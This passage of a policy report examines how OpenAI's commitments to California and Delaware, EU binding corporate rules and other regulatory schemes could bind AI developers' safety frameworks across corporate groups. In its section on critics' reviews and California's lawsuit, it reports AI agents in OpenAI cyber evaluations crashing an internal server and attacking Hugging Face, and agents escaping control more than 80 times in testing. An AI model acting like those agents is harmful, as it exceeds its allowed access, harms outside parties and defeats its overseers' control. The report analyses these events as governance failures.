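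Several promises nevertheless concern OpenAI Group. For example, it must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. If it published nothing, the state's clearest claim would be against the foundation for failing to use its control. The state could also argue that "OpenAI" includes every subsidiary in some of the promises. OpenAI Group could answer that a parent cannot normally sign away a subsidiary's rights and that the memorandum applies "only to the Parties".

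It is also slightly uncertain whether OpenAI Group counts as a subsidiary, because the memorandum does not define the term. Fortune (2026) reports that the foundation owns only 26% of OpenAI Group. The foundation controls the company through special Class N shares, which give it the sole power to appoint directors. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that other shareholders can still remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months.

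Because OpenAI Group has outside shareholders, its directors cannot serve only the foundation, the way directors of a wholly owned subsidiary would serve their parent. Delaware law would ordinarily require them to balance the mission against those shareholders' profits. The two states therefore insisted on a special rule for safety decisions.

### How OpenAI must decide safety questions

OpenAI Group's charter must require its directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security issues. This requirement goes well beyond the ordinary law for public benefit corporations. The arrangement also includes a committee that can overrule the company.

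The foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees "the safety and security processes and practices of the Corporation and its controlled affiliates" in developing and deploying models. It can halt a release or require measures to reduce a risk, even if the model is below the company's own risk thresholds. OpenAI's *Our structure* likewise describes the committee's role as covering all of OpenAI.

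OpenAI could not avoid the committee's oversight by moving model training into a new subsidiary that the foundation controlled. But the committee's "effective approval right" on safety and security, which comes from a contract between the foundation and OpenAI Group, covers only OpenAI Group's actions. If the new subsidiary acted on its own, the committee would probably have to work through OpenAI Group, which could give the subsidiary orders. The state must receive the contract and any material amendment, but OpenAI has not published the contract.

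The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not on OpenAI Group's. He may attend OpenAI Group's board and committee meetings and must receive the information its directors receive. Most of the foundation's other directors serve on both boards, so they have to disregard profit when deciding safety questions and consider it when deciding commercial ones. Experts told CalMatters in October 2025 that the for-profit company could end up in control in practice.

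The mission-only rule leaves room for judgement. OpenAI has not publicly explained which decisions it treats as safety and security issues, and a director could honestly believe that releasing a model early and widely serves humanity. The Los Angeles Times notes that OpenAI has previously presented broad release as one of the better ways to make AI safe. To prove a breach, a state would need evidence that directors had weighed something else, such as the share price. Not For Private Gain points to a possible source of bias in the foundation's warrant, a right to receive extra shares if OpenAI Group's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

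### Notice and remedies

The memorandum gives California several kinds of information:

- At least 21 days before the foundation consents to a change of control, a change to OpenAI Group's mission, a material cut in its own special rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state, it must notify the attorney general.
- It must give advance notice of material changes to the safety committee's authority, though the memorandum sets no number of days.
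- Members of the foundation's strategy committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior staff of OpenAI Group every quarter.

California can hire experts at the foundation's expense to review a transaction that requires 21 days' notice. It can't veto the transaction, so Attorney General Rob Bonta would have to use the three weeks to negotiate or go to court. Delaware also receives notice of significant changes in governance.

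OpenAI does not have to notify either state before it rewrites its safety framework or releases a dangerous model. The attorney general might learn about such a decision at the next quarterly meeting or from the news.

The memorandum sets no penalty for a breach. It sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, where Bonta could ask for an order requiring the foundation to keep a specific promise. He could also use his existing powers over charities, for example by asking a court to remove directors who had seriously neglected their duties. He relied on information from OpenAI when he agreed not to object, so he might be able to reopen the matter if that information turned out to be false. A consent order would give a regulator the simpler remedy of civil penalties.

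The memorandum is more durable than any framework described so far because it has no expiry date and neither side can end it alone. OpenAI's directors can rewrite the Preparedness Framework at a board meeting, but they need California's written consent to end the memorandum.

### A duty to follow a process, not the framework

The memorandum never names the Preparedness Framework. It governs who decides, what they may consider and whom they must tell, but leaves the content of the safeguards to those decision-makers. Its closest reference to the framework is the phrase "applicable risk thresholds", which appears only to make clear that the committee can be stricter than the thresholds. No clause requires the committee to hold back a model that has crossed a threshold.

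OpenAI could therefore break either document while obeying the other. The table shows how four hypothetical events might turn out. These outcomes are inferences, since no court has interpreted either document.

| Event | The memorandum | The Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Group releases a model without a safeguard the framework requires, after the committee has approved the release for reasons of mission alone | Probably no breach | Breach |
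| OpenAI Group completes every required test, but its directors approve the release to raise the share price | Breach | No breach |
| The committee halts a model that is below every threshold, and OpenAI Group releases it anyway | Breach | No breach of the thresholds |
| OpenAI Group deletes a demanding test from the framework with the committee's approval | Probably no breach if the directors considered only the mission | No breach once the change takes effect |

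The OpenAI Charter raises a similar problem. It is a 2018 statement of principles, separate from the company's legal charter, and the memorandum requires OpenAI Group to publish it. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. Not For Private Gain welcomed the clause but pointed out that the promise would legally bind OpenAI Group only if it were in the company's certificate of incorporation, and it is not.

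California's SB 53 covers part of what the memorandum leaves out, since it requires OpenAI to follow a framework. But in May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. The new document lacks the promise to stop further development when a model reaches a critical level of capability. It also says only that OpenAI "may solicit" outside input, while the older one provides for outside evaluations. Like Anthropic, OpenAI now keeps some of its most demanding promises outside the document it wrote for regulators.

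Not For Private Gain also says that the new document mostly covers models released to outsiders. SB 53 requires a framework to address internal use, so the attorney general could argue that the document is incomplete if it does neglect such use.

### The critics' verdict after a year

Not For Private Gain reviewed the commitments one by one in September 2026. Tyler Whitmer of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, Nathan Calvin of Encode and their co-authors had opposed the restructuring, and acknowledged that much of the relevant information was not public.

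They found some evidence that the safety committee had used its power. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked to delay a model, that it had caused other delays by asking for more data, and that the company had not pushed back. They rated OpenAI as compliant on this commitment and several others, including the foundation's right to appoint OpenAI Group's directors.

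They were much more doubtful about the mission-only rule, which they marked "potentially noncompliant" because of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's staff had connected suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and restarted its cyber evaluations three days later, and the attack followed within days. The company's system for monitoring its models' reasoning was not running on those evaluations.

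These facts suggest serious carelessness, but they do not show that directors put profit ahead of the mission. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the directors or the committee took part in the decisions. The rule governs how directors decide, so OpenAI could argue that a bad decision by engineers did not break it. A state might respond that the committee had to oversee the company's safety processes and failed to do so if no warning reached its members.

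The paper also found no public sign that the committee had its own staff, although the memorandum obliges OpenAI Group to give the foundation the people and resources it reasonably needs. It criticised the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had not updated since April 2025 despite promising a review at least once a year. OpenAI had designated its Astra model as critical in cybersecurity before the framework set out any safeguards for that level. The paper gave the company some credit for announcing in August that it would update the framework and slow its training in the meantime.

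OpenAI met one deadline soon afterwards. The memorandum gave the foundation a year to have a second director who did not also sit on OpenAI Group's board. The foundation appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on 9 September, about six weeks early, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. The report card still calls this inadequate because nine of the foundation's 11 directors sit on both boards.

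OpenAI has rejected the broader charge that it neglects safety. After California sued, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the state appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory had found (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He pointed to OpenAI's technical reports, stronger safeguards and continuing cooperation with the attorney general. The company had earlier said the safety committee would oversee its investigation of the attack.

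### What the two states have done

Neither state is known to have sued over a breach of the 2025 commitments. California Attorney General Bonta based his November suit on general law, though he filed it in the court that the memorandum designates for disputes. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. An order against the foundation would require it to use its control over the business.

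The complaint also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" while assuring the public that it tested its models under strict control. Bonta is using the company's policies as evidence of deception, as the FTC did with privacy policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents. If OpenAI did refuse, that could support a separate claim under the memorandum, which requires it to provide "timely information about its operations" for the regular meetings.

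Unfair competition law gives Bonta a financial remedy that the memorandum lacks. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that he is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for every violation and any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also wants court orders that would change how OpenAI operates.

Delaware has moved more slowly. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported on 2 November that the state's Department of Justice had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. Delaware could use any documents it obtains to check whether directors followed the mission-only rule, which outsiders have been unable to check.

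### Can a founder or donor enforce the original promises?

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it tens of millions of dollars, later sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, claiming that they had abandoned the charitable purpose of his gifts. The law usually leaves such claims to the attorney general, because a donor gives up any interest in the money, but the federal judge let Musk take his claim of breach of charitable trust to trial in the spring of 2026.

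In May the jury, advising the judge on this claim, found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding. The case therefore did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises. A large donor who sues in time may still be able to enforce a charity's purpose, but the case does not help customers or people whom a model might harm.

The attorneys general remain the only people with a clear right to enforce the 2025 commitments. Campaigners can press them to act. A coalition letter published by the Economic Security Project asks Bonta to evaluate whether the foundation's governance and its adherence to the memorandum protect it against conflicts of interest. But campaigners cannot make him sue, and a future attorney general might be less interested.

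### Why most developers are beyond the states' reach

California and Delaware could bargain with OpenAI because a charity owned valuable assets and wanted to restructure. Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX have no charity in control of their AI businesses. If Anthropic changed its trust or Google reorganised DeepMind, no attorney general could object on behalf of a charity's beneficiaries. A state would need another law to rely on, or something else the company wanted, such as a government contract.

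In November 2026, four nonprofits used general law to sue all five groups in San Francisco. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names seven companies, including two each from the OpenAI and SpaceX groups. Whitmer is one of the lawyers.

Unlike the attorney general, private claimants under that law must show that they lost money or property. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), California's Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this test if it diverted staff time to fight a practice that threatened its mission. The nonprofits may be able to meet it through their work on AI. If they succeed, a court could order changes at companies that never had a charity to protect, and the order would name the companies it binds.

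## How do binding corporate rules bind a whole group?

EU privacy law lets a corporate group adopt *binding corporate rules*, which hold companies throughout the group to one policy that their parent cannot quietly rewrite. A regulator approves the rules, each participating company accepts them in a legally binding form, and people whose data the group handles can sue over a breach. National regulators agreed on a joint approval procedure in 2005, according to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2025), which brings those regulators together. Since 2018, Article 47 of the GDPR has explicitly provided for binding corporate rules.

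### Why a group needs a legal basis to send data to itself

Luxembourg's privacy regulator, the CNPD, reproduces the GDPR's rules on sending personal data abroad in *CHAPTER V*. Under Article 44, a company may transfer personal data outside the EU only if it meets the conditions in that chapter. (The EU here includes Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which also apply the GDPR.) The law makes no exception for affiliates. Suppose Sales, in the fictional group, is an Irish company, and Overseas wants to analyse its customer records. Sales needs a legal basis for that transfer, just as it would if Overseas were an unrelated company.

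Sales has three main options:

- **An adequacy decision.** If the European Commission has decided that Overseas's country protects personal data adequately, Sales can send the records without further safeguards.
- **Standard clauses.** Sales and Overseas can sign a contract whose text the Commission has adopted. They do not need a regulator's approval.
- **Binding corporate rules.** The group can write its own rules and have a regulator approve them.

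Standard clauses are the simplest choice for a single data transfer. But in a large group, many companies in the EU may send data to many affiliates elsewhere, and the group has to update the contracts after every reorganisation. Binding corporate rules let the group manage all its transfers under one policy.

Binding corporate rules come in two kinds. Controller rules cover data the group uses for its own purposes, such as staff records. Processor rules cover data it handles for outside customers, as an IT services company does. The details below concern controller rules.

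### What Article 47 demands

Article 47 says that the regulator "shall approve" a group's rules if they meet three conditions:

1. They legally bind every member concerned and its employees, and every such member applies and enforces them.
2. They expressly give enforceable rights to the people whose data the group handles.
3. They contain at least 14 listed elements.

According to Thomas Helbing's legal commentary *Binding Corporate Rules (BCR)*, a group that meets these conditions is in principle entitled to approval and can challenge a refusal in court. The regulator therefore has less freedom to bargain than the attorneys general had over OpenAI's restructuring.

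Under the 14 elements, the rules must identify the group's members and describe the transfers. They must apply the main data protection principles, such as limits on what the data is used for and how long the group keeps it. They must state individuals' rights and how to complain, and name a company in the EU that accepts liability. The remaining elements concern supervision: training, audits, a person in charge of compliance, and cooperation with the regulator.

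"Every member concerned" can mean only some of the companies in the group. Applicants use the form in the EDPB's *Recommendations 1/2022 on the Application for Approval* (2023) to state whether the rules bind the whole group and, if not, which members are exempt and why. But a company may receive data under the rules only once it is bound by them and able to comply. Overseas must therefore join if it wants the customer records on this basis, while Parent could probably stay out if it never handles them.

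### How the companies become bound

Binding corporate rules bind a group mainly through an intra-group agreement, which each participating company signs. The EDPB calls a contract the most straightforward instrument, because every EU country allows outsiders to enforce a contract that gives them rights. Some countries also allow one company to bind the others by unilateral declaration, provided it has the legal power to do so and accepts liability for them.

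Sales and Overseas are sister companies, so share ownership gives Sales no power to make Overseas follow the rules. Overseas can give Sales that power by signing a contract to follow the rules and let Sales enforce them. The group has to explain in its application how the company that accepts liability can enforce the rules against the other members.

The rules must bind employees too. A group can put a clause in their employment contracts, sign separate agreements with them or use a collective agreement, in each case with penalties for breaches. If it relies on an internal policy instead, it has to show that the policy is legally binding and that the group will enforce it.

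Finally, the rules must give individuals the right to enforce them as third-party beneficiaries, meaning outsiders whom the companies intended the agreement to benefit. The county that sued drug companies in *Astra* lost because it had no such right. An individual can enforce the rules on security, access to data, deletion and compensation, among others, but not those on internal procedures, such as the details of training and audits.

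### The company that answers for the others

Article 47 of the GDPR requires a group company in the EU to accept liability for breaches by members outside the EU. Under the EDPB's recommendations, individuals must also have the same rights against that company as if it had committed the breach itself, and EU courts must have jurisdiction.

Suppose Sales has accepted this role. Overseas leaves the customer records on an unprotected server, and a thief uses them to take €2,000 from a customer in Dublin. She can sue Sales in Ireland. She must prove her loss and point to facts that make it likely a breach of the rules caused it, such as the thief having details she had given only to Sales. Sales must then prove that no breach took place or that Overseas was not responsible for it. If Sales can prove neither, it must compensate her, even though its own staff did nothing wrong.

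Under binding corporate rules, a person harmed by Overseas doesn't have to sue abroad, pierce the corporate veil or find out what happened inside Overseas, as someone harmed by a foreign affiliate usually would. Her claim would still be worth little if Sales had no money, so the group must confirm when it applies for approval, and again every year, that the liable company has enough assets or has made other arrangements to pay.

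### Training, complaints and audits

A group must have a training programme before its binding corporate rules can be approved. The programme must cover staff who regularly handle personal data or build the tools that process it, and teach them what to do when a public authority asks for data.

Anyone whose data the group has transferred can complain about any member. The group must report within one month on what it has done, or within three months if the case is complex. The complainant can also go straight to a regulator or a court.

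The group must audit its compliance regularly and whenever there are signs of a breach. It decides how often to schedule the regular audits according to the risk. The auditors may be its own staff if the rules guarantee their independence. They report to the privacy officer, to the board of the company that accepted liability and, where appropriate, to the ultimate parent's board. Regulators can ask for the results, and the group may not withhold them as business secrets. Every member must also accept inspections, on its premises if necessary, and obey the regulators' decisions about the rules.

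### Who can change the rules

In the contract between DeepMind and Google, a common owner could have told both sides to agree to an amendment. Parent could do the same with an intra-group agreement, but under binding corporate rules the group must tell the regulators about the change. If the change might reduce protection or significantly affect the rules, the group must notify them in advance and explain its reasons. The regulators then assess whether the change needs a new approval. The recommendations set no waiting period, so this safeguard is weaker than an express veto. But a group that made the change without a necessary approval would risk losing its legal basis for the transfers.

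The group reports other changes once a year, and has to write to the regulators even if nothing has changed. It must also keep individuals informed and tell every member of a change without undue delay.

Regulators can raise the standard after approving a group's rules. When the EDPB tightened its requirements in June 2023, it told groups with approved controller rules to comply in their 2024 annual update. Most did not need new approval, because the changes were meant to improve protection.

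### How a group obtains approval

The procedure involves regulators across the EU, because a group can use approved rules for transfers from any member state.

1. **Choosing a lead.** The group proposes one national regulator, usually where it has its European headquarters. The other regulators have two weeks to object, or four if one of them asks for more time.
2. **First review.** The lead regulator comments on the draft and the group revises it, as many times as necessary.
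3. **Co-review.** One or two other regulators check the new draft. Each has a month to respond, which the lead can extend for good reason.
4. **Comments from all regulators.** They have up to a month to comment on the consolidated draft. If disagreements persist, they can hold a joint session to settle what to ask of the group.
5. **The EDPB's opinion.** The lead sends its draft decision to the board. Article 64 GDPR gives the board eight weeks to issue an opinion, with a possible extension of six.
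6. **Decision.** If the opinion endorses the draft, the lead approves the rules. If it requires amendments, the lead normally has the group make them first.

The board's opinion is not binding in itself, but if the lead regulator refuses to follow it, another regulator or the Commission can refer the dispute to the board for a binding decision. This makes it hard for a group to benefit from choosing a lenient regulator. In the earlier stages, a fellow regulator's silence counts as consent, but the group never receives approval by default.

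HCL Tech, an Indian IT company, reached the fifth step in 2026. The EDPB's *Binding Corporate Rules* lists Opinion 27/2026 on the company's controller rules and Opinion 28/2026 on its processor rules, both on draft decisions by Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The Irish regulator had recently completed the final step for another group, CSG. The EDPB's *Approval of the Processor Binding Corporate Rules of CSG* (2026) dates that decision to 8 January and refers to an opinion from 2025.

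Approval confirms that a group's rules meet Article 47, but not that the group follows them or that any particular transfer is lawful. An applicant has to acknowledge this at board level.

### How many groups have rules, and how long approval takes

More than 100 groups had completed the earlier procedure before the GDPR took effect in May 2018. The European Commission lists them separately, and their approvals remain valid until a regulator amends, replaces or repeals them. Among newer cases, the EDPB issued opinions on AkzoNobel and ABB in February 2026 and considered Infor in May. Its published documents for the year also include opinions on Flutter and TGS. With HCL Tech, that makes at least six groups, a tiny share of the multinationals that send data out of the EU.

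Approval can take years. Accenture applied for approval of its processor rules on 20 March 2019 and received it from the Irish regulator in February 2024, almost five years later, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Decision Approving Processor Binding Corporate Rules of Accenture Global Holdings Limited* (2024). The EDPB's opinion should account for at most 14 weeks of that, so most of the delay probably arose in the earlier rounds of comments. This one case doesn't show how long approval takes on average, and Accenture may have taken some of the time itself, since a round ends only after the applicant has answered.

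The EDPB concedes that the time needed for a positive opinion may deter some applicants. Its 2025 procedure is meant to reduce delays by having regulators settle their disagreements before they go back to the applicant group. Arthur Cox (2025), an Irish law firm, welcomed the clarity but noted that the first review and the co-review have no limit on the number of rounds.

Keeping the rules up to date also takes a lot of work. McDermott's *Get Ready to Update Your Binding Corporate Rules*, another law firm's summary, lists what the 2023 recommendations added, including much more detail on audits, wider rights for individuals and documented assessments of foreign governments' requests for data. Groups with processor rules may face similar work, because the board published draft recommendations for those rules in January 2026. Digital Policy Alert records that the consultation closed on 2 March.

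Arthur Cox argues that binding corporate rules are worth the effort because they give a group a stable, long-term basis for data transfers that it can adapt as its structure changes. The group can use other safeguards while it waits for approval, which makes the delay less harmful. HCLTech's *Privacy and Data Security Are Built into Our Business Processes* lists adequacy decisions and standard clauses among the legal bases for its transfers.

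### When foreign law overrides the rules

Overseas can promise Sales that it will protect customers' data, but a local law may force it to hand the data to an intelligence agency. An intra-group agreement does not bind the government and cannot change that law.

The Court of Justice dealt with this problem in *Schrems II* (2020). It struck down Privacy Shield, an earlier scheme for sending data to the United States, because US surveillance law did not limit access strictly enough or give people in the EU an effective remedy. It upheld standard clauses but required companies to check whether the recipient could honour them under local law. datenschutz notizen, a German privacy blog, attributes the 2023 overhaul of binding corporate rules mainly to that judgment.

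The EDPB now requires Sales to assess the law and practice of Overseas's country before sending any data. If that law or practice would prevent Overseas from following the rules, Sales must add protection, such as encryption, or keep the data in the EU. If Overseas later receives a government request for the data, Overseas must notify Sales if the law allows, challenge the request if there are reasonable grounds to think it unlawful, and disclose as little as it can.

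These duties cannot keep a determined government from accessing data, but they can require the group to stop sending it more. Their weakness is that the companies make the assessment themselves. Regulators do not review it when they approve the rules, though they can ask for it later. The problem has eased for transfers to the United States since 2023, because new US limits on surveillance apply whichever safeguard a company uses.

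### What happens when a member breaks the rules

If Overseas uses the customer records for a purpose that the rules forbid, Sales must suspend the transfers. Sales can demand that Overseas return or delete everything it has received, including copies, if the breach is substantial or persistent, or if Overseas does not resume compliance within a month at most.

A regulator can also suspend transfers to a recipient outside the EU under Article 58 GDPR, and Article 83 allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for unlawful transfers. The GDPR does not list breaking approved rules as a separate offence, so a regulator would probably have to argue that the breach made the transfers unlawful.

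Regulators have imposed large fines over transfers within groups. In 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Facebook users' data to its US parent, and ordered it to suspend the transfers. In 2024 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €290 million for sending drivers' data to its US headquarters without a valid safeguard. In 2025 the Irish regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could access European users' data. All three companies said they would appeal.

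None of those cases concerned binding corporate rules. Meta and TikTok had relied on standard clauses, and Uber had stopped using them. No well-known fine or suspension was based on a breach of approved rules, though regulators may have settled complaints without publicity.

Defenders of binding corporate rules could argue that a group willing to spend years getting its rules approved is likely to follow them. Critics could reply that nobody checks compliance very closely. Public information cannot settle the matter, because groups give audit results to regulators only on request. The register entry in EDPB's *CSG* (2026) shows that CSG has approved rules and lists the lead regulator, the type of rules and the categories of people they protect, but it does not show whether CSG follows the rules.

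### Why groups accept these duties

No law forces a group to adopt binding corporate rules. Groups accept the audits, inspections and liability because approval lets them transfer personal data to group members outside the EEA, which Article 44 of the GDPR otherwise forbids. A group that transfers data without a valid safeguard can be fined, as Uber was.

Standard clauses also lift that ban and need no approval, which limits what regulators can demand. If regulators made the rules too burdensome, more groups would choose the clauses instead. The modest number of new cases suggests that many already do.

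But a group that depends on its approved rules cannot drop them as freely as it could drop a voluntary AI safety framework. If Parent cancelled the intra-group agreement, Sales would need another safeguard before it could lawfully send Overseas any more data. Overseas would still have to protect any records it kept.

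## Could a regulator approve a safety framework for a whole group?

A regulator could approve one safety framework for a whole corporate group if a legislature gave it the power. No legislature in California, New York, Illinois or the EU has done so. Nobody appears to have published a proposal to extend binding corporate rules, which groups adopt under privacy law for sending data abroad, to AI safety. The closest proposal is in *Unlocking the Potential of Binding Corporate Rules (BCRs) in Health Data Transfers* (2024), which recommends adding international standards on AI risk to the rules for health data. Those rules would still protect patients' data, not people whom a model might endanger. No regulator has tested a similar scheme for safety frameworks, so the idea remains an analogy from privacy law.

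### What current law supplies

Binding corporate rules combine seven elements, and the AI laws contain only parts of them.

| Element | California | New York | Illinois | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A permission or benefit that depends on approval | No | No, but a large developer needs an ownership statement on file to operate | As in New York | No |
| A body with power to approve | No | No | No | Only for commitments that a provider offers in a particular case |
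| An agreement that binds each company in the group | No | No | No | No |
| A company that answers for the others | No | No | No | No |
| Outsiders with a right to complain | No, though the law protects some staff who report | No | No, though the law protects some staff who report | Business customers can complain about a provider, but the general public cannot |
| Control over changes | Publication afterwards | Publication afterwards | Publication afterwards | Signatories of the Code send updates to the AI Office |
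| Audit | Voluntary | Voluntary | Every year from 2028 | The AI Office can evaluate a model |

The ownership statements in New York and Illinois do not fill the first gap, because a developer with a poor framework may keep operating as long as its list of shareholders is accurate.

The EU comes closer to a review before release. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), a signatory of the Code of Practice must confirm its framework at least two weeks before putting a model on the market. The signatory then has five business days to send the AI Office a copy, so the office should have about a week to read a new framework before the release. The company does not have to wait for the office's comments.

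The missing permission is the most serious gap, because groups accept binding corporate rules to do something the GDPR otherwise forbids. A legislature could create a similar incentive for AI in several ways. It could require approval before a developer releases a model, which would give the regulator the most power and cause the most disruption. It could reserve government contracts for groups with approved frameworks, though groups that did not want those contracts could ignore the scheme. Or it could forbid a developer from sharing the weights of a dangerous model with its affiliates until a regulator has approved the group's framework. This last option is closest to the GDPR's ban on data transfers. It would not affect a company that does not share its models, and it would apply at the moment a second company gains the ability to misuse the model.

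The US government has already held back models without such a law. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration in effect limited the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and requested a temporary delay to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. ARI calls this a de facto licensing scheme and wants a defined procedure instead. Without one, a company cannot know what it must do to get permission, and the public has no way to learn what the company promised in return.

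### Promises that US nuclear operators can and cannot change

Regulators in other industries already turn companies' plans into legal duties. For example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) writes some of a reactor operator's promises into the operator's licence. Other promises remain *regulatory commitments*, written statements to the NRC that the operator will take a particular action.

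Suppose an operator promises to inspect a pump every six months. If the promise is a licence condition, missing an inspection is a violation. To change the interval, the operator must apply for a licence amendment, and people affected by the change can ask for a hearing. If the promise is only a regulatory commitment, the operator can change it under its own procedure, and breaking it is not in itself a violation. NRC staff generally reserve licence conditions for promises too important to safety for the operator to change alone.

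A framework that a developer sends to the EU AI Office resembles a regulatory commitment, because the regulator knows about it but the company can still rewrite it. If the regulator approved the framework, its most important parts would become something like licence conditions.

The NRC also lets an operator change the plant and procedures described in its safety analysis without permission, unless the change would alter the licence's technical specifications or meet one of eight criteria, such as more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident. The operator first decides whether a change needs permission and keeps a record for NRC inspectors. An AI regulator could use the same method to separate minor edits to a framework from changes that weaken it.

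A nuclear licence binds the companies it names, which need not include the parent. But nobody can take control of a licensed company without the consent of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). When asked for consent, the NRC has made sure that the new parent promises financial support, and has then barred the operator from cancelling that promise without permission.

### Safety systems that the FAA accepts

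The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires US airlines to run a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding hazards, reducing risks and checking that the precautions work. Each airline designs its own system within the FAA's rules, and the system must be acceptable to the agency. In 2024 the FAA extended the requirement to charter operators, air tour companies and many aircraft manufacturers.

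The duty comes from the FAA's regulations, so an airline cannot avoid it by deleting a procedure. The airline must also name an accountable executive, who controls the money and staff needed for its operations and has final responsibility for safety. An airline that breaks the rules risks a civil penalty or losing its operating certificate.

The system belongs to the certificate holder and does not bind its parent or sister companies, but the 2024 rules require a company that discovers a hazard to tell others who could address it. In the fictional group, a similar duty would require Lab to warn Overseas of a fault in a shared model, but would not require Overseas to act on the warning.

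Boeing's record suggests that a well-written safety management system is not enough on its own. Boeing adopted one voluntarily before the FAA required manufacturers to have them. In February 2024, an expert panel convened by the FAA reported a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and other staff over safety culture, and found that many employees did not understand the system.

### Promises that UK utilities obtain from their owners

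UK regulators can reach a parent company that holds no licence through its licensed subsidiary. Water and energy network licences require the licensee to obtain a legally enforceable undertaking from its *ultimate controller*, the person or company at the top of its group. The controller promises not to do anything that would cause the licensee to break its licence, and to make sure that the other companies it controls do not either.

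A parent might ignore a promise made to its own subsidiary, whose directors it appoints. To address this, the energy licences let the regulator, Ofgem, direct the licensee to enforce the undertaking. They also bar the licensee from making new agreements with the controller or its other companies without Ofgem's consent if the undertaking is missing or the controller has broken it. The water licences contain a similar restriction. A parent that wants to keep doing business with its utility therefore has a reason to sign.

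California could copy this device without setting up an approval system. SB 53 already makes it unlawful for Lab to break its framework. The state could also require Lab to obtain a promise from Parent that neither Parent nor any company it controls will cause Lab to break it. That promise would work well against an order from Parent to skip a test. It would work less well against Overseas, which could misuse a model without causing Lab to break its framework, unless the framework covered what Lab's affiliates do.

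### Agreements with foreign investors

In some foreign takeovers of US companies, the parent signs an agreement directly with the US government. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, reviews these takeovers for national security risks, and the president can block a deal. To obtain clearance, the parent and the US company may sign a *national security agreement*, which can require government-approved directors, outside auditors and limits on the parent's access to data.

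The agreement binds everyone who signs it, and CFIUS can impose penalties for a breach. In 2024 it announced a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile, whose largest shareholder is Germany's Deutsche Telekom, for failing to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data and failing to report some incidents promptly. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, both companies signed an agreement with the government, which also received a "golden share" that lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters.

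CFIUS has this leverage only when a foreign investor makes a deal within CFIUS's jurisdiction, much as the attorneys general had leverage over OpenAI only because OpenAI wanted to restructure. A US group that trains models with US money may never need CFIUS clearance.

| Mechanism | Source of the duty | Does it reach a parent or affiliates? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear licence condition | The licence | Not automatically; the NRC can insist on a parent's financial support when control changes |
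| Aviation safety management system | FAA regulations | No, apart from warnings about hazards |
| UK ultimate controller undertaking | A contract that the licence requires | Yes, the parent directly and other affiliates through it |
| National security agreement | An agreement with the government, backed by statute | Yes, if they sign |

### What California's two new laws do

A regulator that approves a framework needs to know whether the group follows it. On 9 September 2026, California enacted two laws about the people who could check this, but neither law requires developers to hire them.

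SB 813 creates a status, *independent verification organization*, for private assessors. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for this status by 1 January 2028. The agency must consider an applicant's methods, expertise and conflicts of interest, and whether the applicant is independent of the company it assesses and that company's affiliates. An organisation may charge a developer market rates but may not let its fee depend on the result. It must send the agency and the legislature an annual report on its methods.

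The press release *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the arrangement a "voluntary flexible framework". According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier, more ambitious version included a state commission that would have set both minimum standards for legal compliance and advanced standards for safety. The enacted law has no such commission.

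Verification has one modest legal effect. If someone sues over harm that an AI system caused, an audit carried out under a standard identified through SB 813 is relevant but not conclusive evidence. A favourable audit may help Lab argue that it took reasonable care, but it does not give Lab immunity. SB 813 also does not make a company liable merely for failing to meet a standard.

From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from selling or carrying out a covered AI audit without registering with the same agency (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. An audit of whether Lab follows its SB 53 framework would probably qualify.

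The auditor's report must state whether the company followed the internal safety protocols within the audit's scope and disclose important gaps in the evidence. Auditors may not assess their own earlier work or assign anyone who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months. Licensed accountants can meet the rules on reports and independence by following their own professional standards. The state can remove an auditor from the register for a violation and refer the case to the attorney general.

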